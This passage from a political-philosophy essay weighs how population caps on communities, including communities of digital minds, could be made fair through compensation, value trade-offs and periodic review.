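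A rule that presupposes more about which values are acceptable can still burden fewer people. A ban on locust-like values might restrict nobody at first, while a birth cap would restrict every religious group with large families. Such a group might reasonably prefer a rule that openly condemns someone else's values to a cap that applies equally to everyone and forbids its way of life. But the group would risk officials later widening the definition of "locust-like" to include it.

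### Compensation and review

Communities that gain from a cap could compensate those that lose. Patten uses a principle from Rawls to help decide when they should. If justice does not require a public benefit, the people who want it should pay for it in proportion to what they receive. On this principle, if communities can be safe without a cap and their neighbours want one only because they like living among many cultures, the neighbours should pay. If a cap is necessary to treat everyone fairly, liberals would not normally owe compensation, just as they do not owe it to people with expensive tastes.

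Compensating a community in resources may defeat the purpose of the limit. In an open race, a fast-growing community might expect to win 40% of all resources, with 40% left for everyone else and 20% wasted. If a limit holds the community to 1% and prevents the waste, full compensation in resources would bring it back to 40%. The others would have 60%, so they would still gain from avoiding the race, but the community would hold as much as if it had raced. Partial compensation would protect the others better but leave the community worse off than it expected to be after a race. Compensation might also encourage communities to claim expansionist missions they do not have.

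Compensation works better when the two sides want different things. The energy that runs a million digital minds for a thousand years could run a thousand minds for a million years. Either way, it supports a billion years of experience. A community that wants as many happy years as possible might therefore accept a strict limit on how many minds it has if it kept enough energy to make their lives very long, but a community that wants as many separate souls as possible would not.

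Periodic review would make a cap fairer if its original number was based on mistakes about technology or about how fast communities would grow. It would also let losing communities reargue their case, which fits Forethought's advice to make new global arrangements explicitly temporary. But the result could depend on who votes. If every living person has a vote, communities that have grown will have more influence. If only the original claimants or their heirs vote, the communities that benefit from the cap may keep it forever. One compromise would be to require both fast-growing and slow-growing communities to approve any new number, though they would first have to agree on what applies if they can't decide.

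A cap that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. The authorities can raise a cap by allowing more births or copies, but to lower it below the existing population, they would have to shut down digital minds or wait for people to die. Cautious designers would therefore start with a low cap and raise it later. Communities that value growth would bear most of the burden of this caution, since a couple who wanted six children would gain nothing from a review that came after they were too old to have them. The designers could reduce that burden by holding the first reviews early and reserving resources for the people a higher cap would allow.
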